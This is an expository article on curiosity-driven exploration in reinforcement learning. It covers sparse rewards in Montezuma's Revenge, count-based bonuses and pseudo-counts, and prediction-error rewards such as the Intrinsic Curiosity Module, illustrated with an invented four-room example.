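# Curiosity and exploration driven by world-model prediction error

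## Exploration without reward: basic terms and a test example

Curiosity-driven exploration is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. An ordinary reinforcement learning program gets rewards from its task, such as points in a game. A curious one also computes its own reward, either for encountering something that its model of the world failed to predict or for learning from it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made early proposals of this kind in 1990 and 1991, as a way to train predictive models without wasting effort. Most later interest arose because many tasks give rewards so rarely that a program that relies on them alone learns nothing.

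### States, actions and returns

Barto (2012) describes the standard setup in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*. Time is divided into discrete steps. At each step t, the environment is in a state s_t (in chess, the position of the pieces) and the agent takes an action a_t. The state then changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward r_t. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single video game played from the first screen until the last life is lost.

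The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as it can over the future, and the name for that total is the return. Usually later rewards count for less than earlier ones:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, and a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1%.

A reward of zero adds nothing to this sum, and in many problems nearly every reward is zero until the agent has completed a long sequence of actions. Barto calls this the problem of delayed rewards, and much of the field's work aims to reduce it. Many agents learn to predict their return and strengthen any action that raises the prediction, so they can learn before the final reward arrives. But the predictions have to start from some reward that the agent has received. An agent that has seen only zeros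 will predict zero everywhere, so no action will look better than another.

### Why random action fails

The simplest way to find a first reward is to act at random. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action currently estimated to be best. This is enough for some tasks. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) classifies games for the Atari 2600 console, a standard testbed, as easy or hard by whether such local exploration can lead to a high-scoring policy. It lists *Space Invaders* as easy and *Montezuma's Revenge* as hard, among the games with sparse rewards.

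In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player steers a figure through a pyramid of 24 rooms full of traps. The first reward is a key in the first room. To reach it, the figure has to climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, get down a second ladder, jump over a rolling skull and climb a third ladder. Falling or touching the skull kills it. A typical learning agent picks one of 18 actions every four frames, according to *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (2016). Even an agent that plays perfectly can go hundreds of steps between rewards, according to *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

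In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) calculate the chance of getting the key by multiplying the chances of completing each of five stages, starting with getting down the first ladder and then the rope. If each stage had a one-in-ten chance (an invented figure), only one attempt in 100,000 would succeed. For the real game, they report that uniformly random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

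The blind cliff walk is a toy problem that illustrates the same point. An agent starts at one end of a line of N states. In each state, one action moves it forward and the other drops it off the cliff and back to the start. It is rewarded only at the far end. An agent acting at random needs on the order of 2^N steps to get there once, which is about a million for N = 20 and a trillion for N = 40.

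Trained agents did no better on the real game. The deep Q-network (DQN), a system that learned many Atari games from the screen alone, still scored 0 with ε-greedy exploration after 200 million frames, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A3C, another standard algorithm, also scored a steady 0 after more than 200 million frames in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and its learned actions tended to kill the figure almost at once. The rarity of reward may not fully explain these scores. At one decision every four frames, 200 million frames contain 50 million decisions, enough for purely random play at the rate above to reach the key about a hundred times. But a learning agent does not stay purely random, and one success among half a million failures probably does little to shift its policy.

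Several methods have since scored highly on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the game is still an unusually clear example of why exploration without reward is hard. Salimans and Chen reached 74,500 points by starting each practice episode near the end of one recorded human playthrough and moving the starting point back as the agent improved. On the cliff walk, this reduces the exploration needed from 2^N to about N², but it requires a demonstration and a simulator that can restart from any saved moment. Go-Explore, the algorithm in *First return, then explore* (2020), returns to places it has already reached before exploring further, and it beat the human record of 1.2 million points.

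### A reward of the agent's own

One remedy is to have a person design denser feedback: a point for the first ladder, a point for the rope. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, object that this is notoriously hard to do well and does not scale to many environments. The alternative is to fill the gaps between outside rewards with rewards that the agent generates itself:

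r = r_ext + β·r_int

The extrinsic reward r_ext comes from the task. The agent computes the intrinsic reward r_int itself, here from novelty or learning, and researchers call it an exploration bonus when they add it to an extrinsic reward. The weight β sets how much r_int counts relative to r_ext. With β = 0, the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner. At the other extreme, Burda and colleagues train on r_int alone.

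The choice of β can determine whether an agent pursues the task. With γ = 0.99, a task reward of 100 that lies 300 steps away is discounted to about 5, while a bonus worth 0.1 per step that never runs out adds up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. An agent that must choose between them will give up the task. This is why it matters whether an intrinsic reward fades once there is nothing left to learn.

The rest of the learning algorithm can stay the same. Barto quotes Schmidhuber as saying, "There is no need for devising a separate system." Whatever mechanism learns to pursue points will also learn to pursue novelty. The usual diagram shows reward coming from the environment, and Barto explains that this still holds when an animal or robot computes its own reward. The "agent" in the theory is only the part that learns from reward, so the part that computes the reward counts as environment even if it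 is inside the same body.

### World models and two kinds of uncertainty

Many intrinsic rewards need an expectation to compare events with, and a world model supplies it. A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, write it as

p_θ(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t),

the probability of each possible next state, next observation o_{t+1} and reward, given the present state and action. The symbol θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. People rely on something comparable when they cross their own kitchen in the dark. The one-step part of such a model is the forward model: push this glass over the edge of the table and it will fall. Chaining one-step predictions gives a forecast of many steps.

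A single observation often does not reveal the whole state, as when a camera shows a closed door but not the room behind it. The model then has to summarize past observations and actions. A compact, learned summary of them is called a latent state. Whatever form the states take, the prediction error is the distance between what the forward model f predicted and what the agent then observed, commonly the squared distance ‖f(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖².

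Two kinds of uncertainty can make a prediction wrong. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data, so more experience can remove it. For example, a newcomer to a town does not know when the last bus leaves, but can find out from the timetable. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much experience is gathered. Someone who has rolled a fair die ten thousand times is no better at guessing the next roll.

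A coin with an unknown bias shows both at once. Let p be its chance of landing heads, and score heads as 1 and tails as 0. The variance of the next toss, as the observer should see it, splits into two parts:

total variance = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The first term is the aleatoric part, the scatter that would remain if p were known. The second is the epistemic part, the observer's doubt about p itself. Before any toss, with every bias equally likely, the parts are 1/6 and 1/12, which sum to 1/4. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the epistemic part has fallen from 0.083 to about 0.002 and the aleatoric part has risen to about 0.248. The total is still 1/4, so the next toss is as hard to predict as the first, even though the observer has learned nearly everything there is to know about the coin. A measure based only on the total would not detect this learning.

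The border between the two kinds depends partly on the agent, because "random" in practice means random given what the agent can observe and what its model can represent. A coin in flight follows ordinary mechanics, so an observer with a good enough camera could predict some tosses.

### The proposals of 1990–91

Schmidhuber set out the basic idea in his 1990 dissertation at the Technical University of Munich and again in a conference paper. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) couples a controller that acts with a world model that predicts. The controller receives reward whenever the model's prediction does not match reality, so it learns to bring about situations that the model predicts badly. The model trains on those situations and usually improves, so the mismatch shrinks and the reward falls. "Boredom" here means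 only this fall in reward, which leads the controller to move on to something else.

Schmidhuber described the scheme's main defect within the year. In a partly random environment, the model keeps making errors about the random part, and the controller keeps collecting reward there although the model cannot be expected to improve. His second paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), identifies two ways to waste training time, exploring what the model already predicts well and exploring where it is unlikely to improve. The paper in substance distinguishes epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, though it doesn't use those terms. Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the change in the reliability of the model's predictions instead of their error, an approach that later work developed under the name of learning progress. He added this term unweighted to any external reward, which amounts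 to β = 1.

He tested the repaired version in a two-dimensional world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random and partly fixed, and measured the model's error on the fixed reactions only. That error fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve. The experiment was small, and random search is a weak baseline. The experiment did not compare the repaired agent with the earlier one that sought out error, so it does not isolate how much the repair contributed.

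Curiosity as a reward signal is one interpretation of intrinsic motivation, a broad idea from psychology. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) classified the computational versions in *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* and refined the classification in a follow-up, *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* It has three families. Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent predicted with what happened. Competence-based rewards depend on how close the agent came to reaching goals it set itself. Morphological rewards depend on relations among the sensors at a single moment, such as synchronized sound and movement. Prediction error and learning progress both belong to the knowledge-based family.

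Oudeyer and Kaplan also warn against confusing "intrinsic" with "internal". They define an intrinsic reward as one that depends only on how pieces of information compare with one another, regardless of what they are about. A child who does homework to get a dream job has an internal motive, but it is extrinsic. Similarly, a robot's low-battery signal arises inside the robot but is not an intrinsic reward, because its value as a reward depends on what the signal means.

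### The four-room example

A small invented world makes the differences between these rewards easier to see. An agent stands in a hall with four doors. At each step it chooses a door and observes what is in the room. It then returns to the hall from three of the four rooms. No room gives extrinsic reward.

Room A always shows 0. Room B shows +1 or −1 at random, with equal chances. Room C has a large panel of lights, each showing +1 or −1, in a pattern that is the same on every visit. Room D is a pit, and an agent that steps in can't leave and makes no further observations.

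Suppose the forward model starts by predicting 0 for everything and, after each visit, moves each prediction 0.5% of the way towards what it has just observed. In room A, its predictions are correct from the start. In room B, its prediction stays near 0, which is the best available guess, and its squared error stays at about 1. In room C, the squared error, averaged over the lights, starts at 1 and falls to roughly e^(−n/100) after n visits.

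| Room | What it shows | Error at first | After 100 visits | After 300 visits | What remains uncertain in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
| B | +1 or −1 at random | 1 | about 1 | about 1 | every outcome (aleatoric) |
| C | a fixed pattern | 1 | 0.37 | 0.05 | nothing (the uncertainty was epistemic) |
| D | a pit | unknown | no second visit | no second visit | everything |

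On the first visit, rooms B and C look equally surprising. An agent can tell them apart only by visiting them repeatedly, so it has to spend some time on noise before it can recognize it.

Without an intrinsic reward, every policy in this world has a return of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer one door to another. If it picks doors at random, it falls into the pit after four choices on average, long before it could learn the pattern in room C. A designer with a simulator can put the agent back in the hall and begin a new episode, but random choice yields only one visit to room C per fall on average, so making three hundred visits takes about three hundred falls. Outside a simulator, the agent cannot restart after its first fall.

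We can test any intrinsic reward by checking how much of it the agent receives in each room, and for how long. A well-behaved reward would give little or nothing in A, stop in B once the agent has had a fair chance to see that the outcomes are random, and continue in C until the agent has learned the pattern. Not every intrinsic reward does this. Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology includes a reward for familiarity, a constant divided by the prediction error, which would grow without limit in room A and keep the agent there permanently. Room D is the hardest to get right. Before its first visit, the agent knows less about the pit than about any other room, so most novelty rewards would draw it there, and the only observation that could correct the mistake comes too late to use.

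## Counting visits and optimism about the unknown

The simplest way to measure novelty is to count how often the agent has taken each action in each state. The agent then adds a bonus to its reward that shrinks as the count grows. Researchers have proved that, in small worlds, an agent with the right bonus will act almost as well as possible on all but a limited number of steps. The proofs rely on optimism under uncertainty, the principle that an agent should value anything it has not tried enough as highly as the evidence still allows.

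### An estimate that corrects itself

Overestimating an untried option leads to the visit that corrects the estimate. A diner in a new town might assume that every restaurant is excellent until a meal there shows otherwise. If the assumption is right, the diner eats well, and if it is wrong, one or two meals correct it. A diner who assumes that untried restaurants are bad never enters them, and so never finds out if that assumption is wrong.

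The multi-armed bandit is the standard mathematical version of this problem. A player faces several slot machines, each with its own unknown average payout between 0 and 1. The player's regret is the payout lost, on average, by not playing the best machine every time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule named UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". The player tries each machine once and from then on picks the machine with the highest value of

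x̄ + √(2 ln t / n)

where x̄ is the machine's average payout so far, n is how often the player has played it, and t is the number of plays on all machines together.

At t = 100, the bonus is about 0.96 for a machine with 10 plays and 0.32 for one with 90. If the first has averaged 0.2 and the second 0.7, their totals are 1.16 and 1.02, so UCB1 plays the first machine next, despite its lower average. If that machine keeps averaging 0.2, four more plays bring its total below the other's and the player switches. The ln t term makes a machine's bonus grow slowly while it goes unplayed, so the player never stops playing any machine permanently.

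The bonus is wide enough that a machine's average has at most a 1/t⁴ chance of exceeding its true mean by more than the bonus, and at most the same chance of falling that far below it. As long as every average is within its bonus of the true mean, UCB1 can pick an inferior machine only while twice that machine's bonus exceeds Δ, the gap between its true mean and the best one. The bonus becomes too small for this after about 8 ln t/Δ² plays of that machine. In 10,000 plays with a gap of 0.5, the inferior machine gets at most about 300 plays on average. Regret therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of plays, and Lai and Robbins had shown in 1985 that no rule can improve on logarithmic growth. With ε-greedy exploration and a fixed ε, regret grows in proportion to the number of plays.

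A rule with a good guarantee may not perform best in practice. On seven test problems, Auer and colleagues found that a version of ε-greedy with a shrinking ε almost always did best when tuned to the problem, but got worse quickly when tuned badly. A refinement of UCB1 that also estimates each machine's variance usually came close without such tuning, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

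### Optimism over many steps

Playing a slot machine leaves the player in the same place, but an agent in a world with many states may have to pass through familiar states to reach something untried. It therefore has to plan using optimistic estimates of what it hasn't tried. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) starts the agent with a deliberately false model of the world, in which every action gives the maximum reward and leads to an imaginary state where the agent keeps receiving it. The agent follows the best plan under this model. Once it has tried an action in a state K times, it replaces the model's false assumptions about that action in that state with the transition frequencies it observed, and plans again.

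On the blind cliff walk, this keeps the number of steps from growing exponentially with N. The environment is deterministic, so K = 1 is enough, and there are 2N state-action pairs to try. Trying each pair takes at most N steps, so the agent needs at most 2N² steps. For N = 20, that is 800 steps, compared with about a million for random play.

Brafman and Tennenholtz describe the agent's policy as "always either optimal or it leads to efficient learning". If the plan keeps to actions that the agent has tried K times, the model is accurate there, so the agent can achieve the value it predicts. That value is at least close to the best achievable, because the model's errors on all other actions are overestimates. Otherwise, the agent has a fair chance of soon trying an action it has tried fewer than K times. This can happen only a limited number of times, so with high probability the agent gets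 near-optimal average reward within a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, the planning horizon and the precision required.

The number of tries R-max needs is polynomial but can still be huge. The proof sets K, the number of tries of each action in each state, at about (4NT·R_max/ε)³, where N is the number of states, T the horizon, R_max the largest reward and ε the tolerated loss. With 20 states, 20 steps, rewards up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, K is about four trillion. Rao and Whiteson, who proposed a modified algorithm in 2012, say that R-max performs poorly in practice because it explores randomly within each state until it has learned that state's parameters with confidence.

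A smoother version lets optimism fade with every visit. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, define an algorithm called MBIE-EB (the last two letters stand for "exploration bonus"), which computes the value Q of action a in state s as

Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′) + β/√n(s,a)

R̂ is the average reward observed so far, and T̂(s′|s,a) is the fraction of tries in which the action led to state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, with the best action a′ taken in each. Without the last term, this is the ordinary calculation of a return from a learned model. The last term is the bonus, and n(s,a) counts how often the agent has tried that action in that state. The bonus is proportional to 1/√n because an average of n random samples typically misses the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n.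 If β is large enough, the bonus is at least as large as the probable error, so Q almost certainly never falls below the true value of acting optimally.

With high probability, MBIE-EB's policy is within ε of optimal on all but a polynomial number of steps. Up to constants and logarithms, that number is |S|²|A|/(ε³(1−γ)⁶), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1−γ)⁶ alone is a trillion. This worst-case bound is probably loose. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) later gave upper and lower bounds that agree up to logarithmic factors.

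Both guarantees assume that the agent recognizes which state it is in, that the states are few enough to list and that rewards have a known upper limit. They also permit the agent to make disastrous mistakes. Strehl and Littman judge the agent's policy from its current state, because early mistakes are inevitable in an unknown world. An agent at the bottom of a pit, where every action is equally useless, is therefore acting optimally, and none of its steps there count as bad. Brafman and Tennenholtz say that their results are mainly of interest where every state can be reached from every other.

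### Counting what never repeats

Counting visits requires the agent to recognize its states, which it usually can't do when they are images. The Atari experiments described below shrink each screen to 42 by 42 pixels with eight shades of grey, which still allows 8^1764 different images, a number with almost 1,600 digits. A skull rolling a little further is enough to make a screen new. The exact count is therefore zero for nearly every screen the agent meets, and nearly all of them earn the same bonus.

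*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* derives a substitute, the pseudo-count, from a density model. A density model assigns each state a probability based on the states seen so far, and it can give a high probability to a screen it has never seen if the screen resembles familiar ones. Let ρ be the probability of a state x before the agent observes it, and ρ′ the probability after the model has trained on one more observation of x. Suppose the model behaved as if it were counting, with N earlier visits to x out of n observations in all. Then

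ρ = N/n  and  ρ′ = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

The model supplies ρ and ρ′, which leaves two equations with two unknowns. The first gives n = N/ρ. Putting this into the second gives ρ′(N/ρ + 1) = N + 1, and solving for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ).

When the model's probabilities are plain frequencies, this formula returns the real count. If x has occurred k times in n observations, then 1 − ρ′ = (n − k)/(n + 1) and ρ′ − ρ = (n − k)/(n(n + 1)). Their ratio is n, and multiplying by ρ = k/n gives k.

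With ρ = 0.01 and ρ′ = 0.0109, the pseudo-count is 0.01 × 0.9891/0.0009, or about 11. If the same observation had raised the probability only to 0.01001, the pseudo-count would have been about 990. The pseudo-count is low when one more observation changes the model a lot, which means that the state was still unfamiliar.

The formula works only if observing a state raises the probability the model assigns to it. Otherwise the count is negative or infinite. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) calls such a model "learning-positive" and adds that its rate of learning has to fall over time. For example, if a model with a fixed rate moves a state's probability 0.5% of the way towards 1 each time the state occurs, then ρ′ = 0.995ρ + 0.005. The formula then gives N = 199ρ, which can never exceed 199 however often the agent returns, so the bonus never falls below a fixed minimum.

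### Pseudo-counts on Atari games

One test of whether pseudo-counts behave like real counts used the game *Freeway*, in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent alternated between waiting for 250,000 frames and walking upwards for 250,000. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero the first time and grew roughly in line with the real count, even though the cars were in different positions at each crossing. But it was only a fraction of the real count, and the ratio between the pseudo-counts for common and rare events did not match the real ratio. By the end, the chicken had been at the start about 140,000 times and at the far side 1,285 times.

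For *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* gave a DQN-type agent a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01) on top of the game score. After 50 million frames, the agent had visited 15 of the 24 rooms in the first level, while the same agent without the bonus had visited two. The agent with the bonus averaged 2,461 points after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million. The often-quoted figure of 6,600 points comes from a single run. These were record results in 2016, but the newer methods described above scored far higher.

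The agent's success depended on both the bonus and a change to how it learned values, which mixed in the returns it actually received. Without that change, an agent with the bonus still explored much more than one without the bonus, but its performance soon collapsed. With the bonus, A3C averaged 1,127 points after 200 million frames when losing a life did not end the episode, but 143 when it did.

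With the bonus, A3C failed to do clearly better than random play on 10 of 60 games, down from 15 without it. The bonus raised the average score in *Zaxxon* from 121 to 7,956, but it lowered the score in *Up and Down* from 34,363 to 8,706 and more than halved it in *H.E.R.O.* Plain A3C had the best score on 26 games and A3C with the bonus on 24. *VDSC* (2024), which proposes a different way to decide when to explore, lists as a general drawback that bonuses distort the feedback from the task and that nobody has settled how large they should be.

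The theory does not help much in choosing the size of β. For 100 states, 4 actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99, a 10% chance of failure and a model built from 100 tries of each action, the formula that Strehl and Littman use gives β ≈ 260. The Atari agents used 0.05 and 0.01, which the researchers found by trying several values. So the agents use a bonus of the same form as MBIE-EB, but the MBIE-EB guarantee does not apply to them.

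### Hash codes and coin flips

A cheaper way to make states repeat is to group them. *#Exploration* (2016) turns each state into a short binary code and counts the codes. Its method, SimHash, first converts the state to a list of numbers g(s), multiplies this by a fixed random matrix A and keeps only the signs:

φ(s) = sgn(A·g(s)), with a bonus of β/√n(φ(s)).

Each row of A defines a random plane through the space of states, and each bit of the code records which side of the corresponding plane the state is on. Two states separated by an angle θ get the same bit with probability 1 − θ/π. States 10 degrees apart get the same 16-bit code about 40% of the time and the same 64-bit code less than 3% of the time.

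The length of the code therefore determines which states count as the same place. If the code is too short, new rooms share a count with old ones, and if it is too long, almost every state is unique again. No length ensures that the code captures the differences that matter. Two screens that differ only in whether the figure holds a key have almost identical pixels, so they will probably share a code, even though the difference is decisive for the player. One response is to count visits using features the agent has learned instead of pixels. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one such method, the φ-exploration bonus.

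*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) estimates visit counts without codes or density models. Each time the agent visits a state, it flips a fair coin that gives +1 or −1, and a neural network learns to predict the result from the state. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction is the average of all flips for that state. This average is +1 or −1 after one visit and close to 0 after many. After n visits, its expected square is exactly 1/n, because the square of each flip contributes 1/n² and the products of different flips average to zero. The absolute value of the network's output is therefore an estimate of 1/√n, the bonus given by the theory.

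One coin gives a poor estimate. After four visits, the flips cancel exactly in 3 cases out of 8, and the state would look as if the agent had seen it infinitely often. The method therefore flips d coins at each visit and averages the squares, which reduces the variance by a factor of d, as *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) explains. The method is attractive because it needs only ordinary regression, with no condition on how the model learns. In the 2023 experiments, it recovered true visit counts much better than earlier methods and beat existing exploration bonuses on most of nine hard tasks, including *Montezuma's Revenge*. The 2025 paper applies it to pairs of prompts and responses, and *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) applies it to language-model reasoning. Random network distillation, a method based on prediction error, also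 works as a rough count.

### Counts in the four rooms

Suppose the agent in the hall counts its visits to each room and receives a bonus of β/√n on the nth visit. The bonus is then the same for rooms A, B and C, falling from β on the first visit to 0.1β on the 100th and 0.058β on the 300th. The noise in room B cannot keep the agent there, because the bonus falls as it does in the other rooms. But the agent divides its time equally among the rooms, so it needs about 900 choices to make the 300 visits that reduce the error in room C to 0.05, and the other 600 go to rooms where its predictions cannot improve.

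In room D, a counting agent does worse than a random one. An untried door always has the largest bonus, so the agent picks a new door each time and falls into the pit after 2.5 choices on average, compared with 4 for random choice. If a designer puts the agent back in the hall with its counts intact, it does better, provided that it plans ahead, because it has learned that the pit ends the supply of bonuses. With γ = 0.99, it will avoid the pit until the bonus for each of the other doors falls below 0.01β per visit, which takes 10,000 visits to each.

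The result for room B depends on the agent counting doors, because a count-based bonus is robust to noise only if the noise does not create new states. If room B had a panel of 100 random lights and the agent counted the patterns it saw, practically every visit would show a new pattern, and the bonus would never fade. The bonus for room C, whose pattern is fixed, would still fade.

### Rarity and learning

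The four rooms also illustrate the main objection to counting. A count measures how often the agent has visited a place, not how much it could still learn there. The agent has nothing to learn in Room A, yet after ten visits the room's bonus is still about a third of β.

One reply, based on the optimism guarantees, is that the visits that look wasted make the agent more certain of each room's average reward. The agent doesn't know at the outset that room A is constant. If the room gave a reward on one visit in 50, ten visits would miss it 82% of the time and 300 visits only 0.2% of the time. In room B, an agent seeking reward needs to know the average outcome, even though it can never predict the next one. The error in its estimate of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of visits, however noisy the room is.

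Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no bonus bounded by a constant times 1/n can give the kind of guarantee that MBIE-EB has. After 100 visits, an average can easily be wrong by 0.1, while a bonus of 1/n has shrunk to 0.01, so a run of bad luck can make the agent abandon a good action forever. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* shows that information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs, is at most 1/N for the pseudo-count N. An agent that rewards itself in proportion to its immediate information gain therefore explores too little to guarantee near-optimal reward. The Atari experiments partly support this. After 200 million frames, the 1/√N bonus did better than a bonus based on a quantity closely related to information gain, and the 1/N bonus did poorly.

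The reply is convincing for a small world in which any action might lead to a reward and the agent has time to try them all. It is much weaker for *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent cannot visit every screen and must choose which to skip. It also does not apply to an agent whose purpose is to learn an accurate model, since the guarantees are about reward, and an agent could meet them without ever learning the pattern in room C. Kolter and Ng's result covers only immediate gains. Orseau and colleagues showed in 2013 that an agent that maximizes the sum of all its future information gains behaves optimally, though that sum is far harder to compute than a count.

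## Prediction error as a reward, and the features it is measured in

Unlike a visit count, prediction error depends on what the agent's model has learned, so a reward based on it can be zero in a dull place from the first visit and still be high in a complicated place after many. Burda and colleagues define this reward as the surprisal of a transition:

r_int = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

Here x is the observation before the action a, and x′ is the observation after it. The function φ turns an observation into a list of numbers, its features, and p is the probability that the forward model assigned to the features of x′. An outcome with a predicted probability of one half gives a reward of 0.69, one with a probability of one in a thousand gives 6.9, and a certain outcome gives zero.

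### From surprisal to squared error

Features usually vary continuously, so the forward model has to supply a probability density. The simplest choice is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the model's prediction f(x, a), with the same fixed variance σ² for each of the d features. The surprisal is then

−log p = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖² / (2σ²) + (d/2)·log(2πσ²)

The second term is the same for every transition, so it cannot measure novelty. Researchers drop it, which leaves the squared prediction error times a constant. Schmidhuber's 1991 reward was an error of this kind, computed on the observations themselves. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) treats this reward and its successors as a single reward with different error measures and features.

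The error falls with familiarity because the forward model trains on the transitions the agent collects. In the four rooms, the agent gets no reward in room A, and its reward in room C fades as the model learns the pattern. Both are improvements on counting. But the agent keeps receiving a reward of about 1 per visit in room B forever, which is the noisy-TV problem.

The agent receives this reward only after it has seen an outcome, so it isn't especially drawn to room D. Once a visit to B or C has given a reward of 1, an agent that takes the best action it knows keeps going back there, and it enters the pit only by a random step. Elsewhere this is a weakness, because nothing leads the agent to a door it has never tried.

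### Why raw pixels work badly

The simplest φ leaves the observation unchanged, so the forward model predicts the next image pixel by pixel. Suppose a figure picks up a key that covers 10 pixels of a 42-by-42 screen, and each of those pixels changes by 1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If the model predicted no change, the squared error is 10. Random flicker with a standard deviation of 0.1 in all 1,764 pixels adds about 17.6 at every step, so it produces a larger reward than picking up the key, even though only the key matters.

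Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. No model will predict the position of each leaf, so the agent stays curious about the leaves indefinitely, even though they don't affect it. Pathak and colleagues divide whatever can change an observation into things the agent controls, things it doesn't control but that can affect it (a car with another driver), and things it doesn't control and that don't affect it (the leaves). Good features would include the first two and leave out the third.

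### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

To avoid listing the relevant things by hand for every environment, Pathak and colleagues let a network find them by learning to guess which action the agent has just taken. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) consists of three neural networks that train while the agent plays.

The encoder takes four successive greyscale frames and reduces them to 288 numbers, the features φ(s). The inverse model takes the features of two successive states and outputs a probability for each action that could have led from one to the other. Its loss is

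L_I = −log(probability assigned to the action actually taken)

With four possible actions, blind guessing gives a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. To reduce the loss, the encoder has to keep information from the two images that reveals the action. When the agent moves left, for example, the walls shift to the right, so representing their position helps. The encoder gains nothing by representing leaves moving in a breeze, because their motion doesn't depend on what the agent does.

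The forward model takes the present features and the action, and predicts the next features. Its loss is

L_F = ½‖f(φ(s_t), a_t) − φ(s_{t+1})‖²

The intrinsic reward is the same quantity multiplied by a scaling factor. The module is trained to reduce 0.8·L_I + 0.2·L_F, while the policy is trained to increase the reward. As in Schmidhuber's first scheme, the forward model keeps removing the errors that the policy is rewarded for finding.

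The inverse model also stops the encoder from giving every image the same features. An encoder trained only on the forward loss could do this, and the reward would vanish because the forward model would never be wrong. The inverse loss prevents this because the agent's action can't be inferred from identical features. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) uses an inverse model in a world model without a curiosity reward, both to stop the features from collapsing and to make them reflect what the agent's actions change.

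### Tests in Doom and Super Mario Bros.

The first test was in VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game *Doom*. The agent had at most 2,100 steps to find a vest in a map of nine rooms joined by corridors. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the vest and no other extrinsic reward. Pathak and colleagues compared three A3C-based agents: one without curiosity, one whose curiosity reward was prediction error in pixels, and one with the ICM.

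The curious agents learned much faster than plain A3C when each episode started at one of 17 places around the map, some of them close to the vest. From a fixed start 270 steps away, plain A3C failed and both curious agents succeeded. From 350 steps away, only the ICM agent ever succeeded, with a perfect score in 66% of runs. Each method had only three runs, so this percentage is imprecise.

A further test replaced 40% of the image with white noise. On the 270-step task, the ICM agent still reached a perfect score, while the pixel agent, which had solved the task without noise, did much worse. This is good evidence that inverse features filter out noise unrelated to the agent's actions. The test did not cover the harder case of noise that the agent itself can switch on.

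Pathak and colleagues also report 100% for the ICM on this task, against 46% for VIME, a method that rewards information gain. This comparison is weaker than the others because the VIME figure came from another paper and VIME used a different learning algorithm.

In *Super Mario Bros.* the agent received no reward from the game, but it learned to cross more than 30% of the first level. Jumping the pit at 38% takes a specific sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent never got over it, so it never saw anything beyond the pit that could have rewarded it for trying.

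Pathak and colleagues then moved the trained agent to other levels. On Level 3, which looks much like Level 1, it covered an average distance of 319 without further training, while an agent trained for longer on Level 3 alone averaged 42. Further training on Level 3 reduced the transferred agent's average to 98. It could not get past a hard spot and had already learned everything before that point, so it received almost no reward and its policy slowly decayed.

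On Level 2, which has night colours, the transferred agent averaged only 32 at first but 466 after further training. Pathak and colleagues say this beats training from scratch for longer, which averaged 456, but the standard errors are 38 and 33, so the difference is too small to show which is better.

The VizDoom transfer result is clearer. An agent first trained on a different map with only a curiosity reward learned the 350-step task faster, and reached a higher reward, than an ICM agent trained from scratch. The pixel agent failed completely when moved to the new map.

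### What inverse features may leave out

The argument for inverse features is that they keep only what the agent can affect, but this may be too little. The four rooms illustrate both points. To guess which door the agent chose, the inverse model only needs to tell the rooms apart, so an encoder that recorded only the room would be good enough. That encoder would leave out the random value in room B, so the agent would no longer be rewarded for noise. But it would also leave out the pattern of lights in room C, so the agent would get no reward for learning the pattern.

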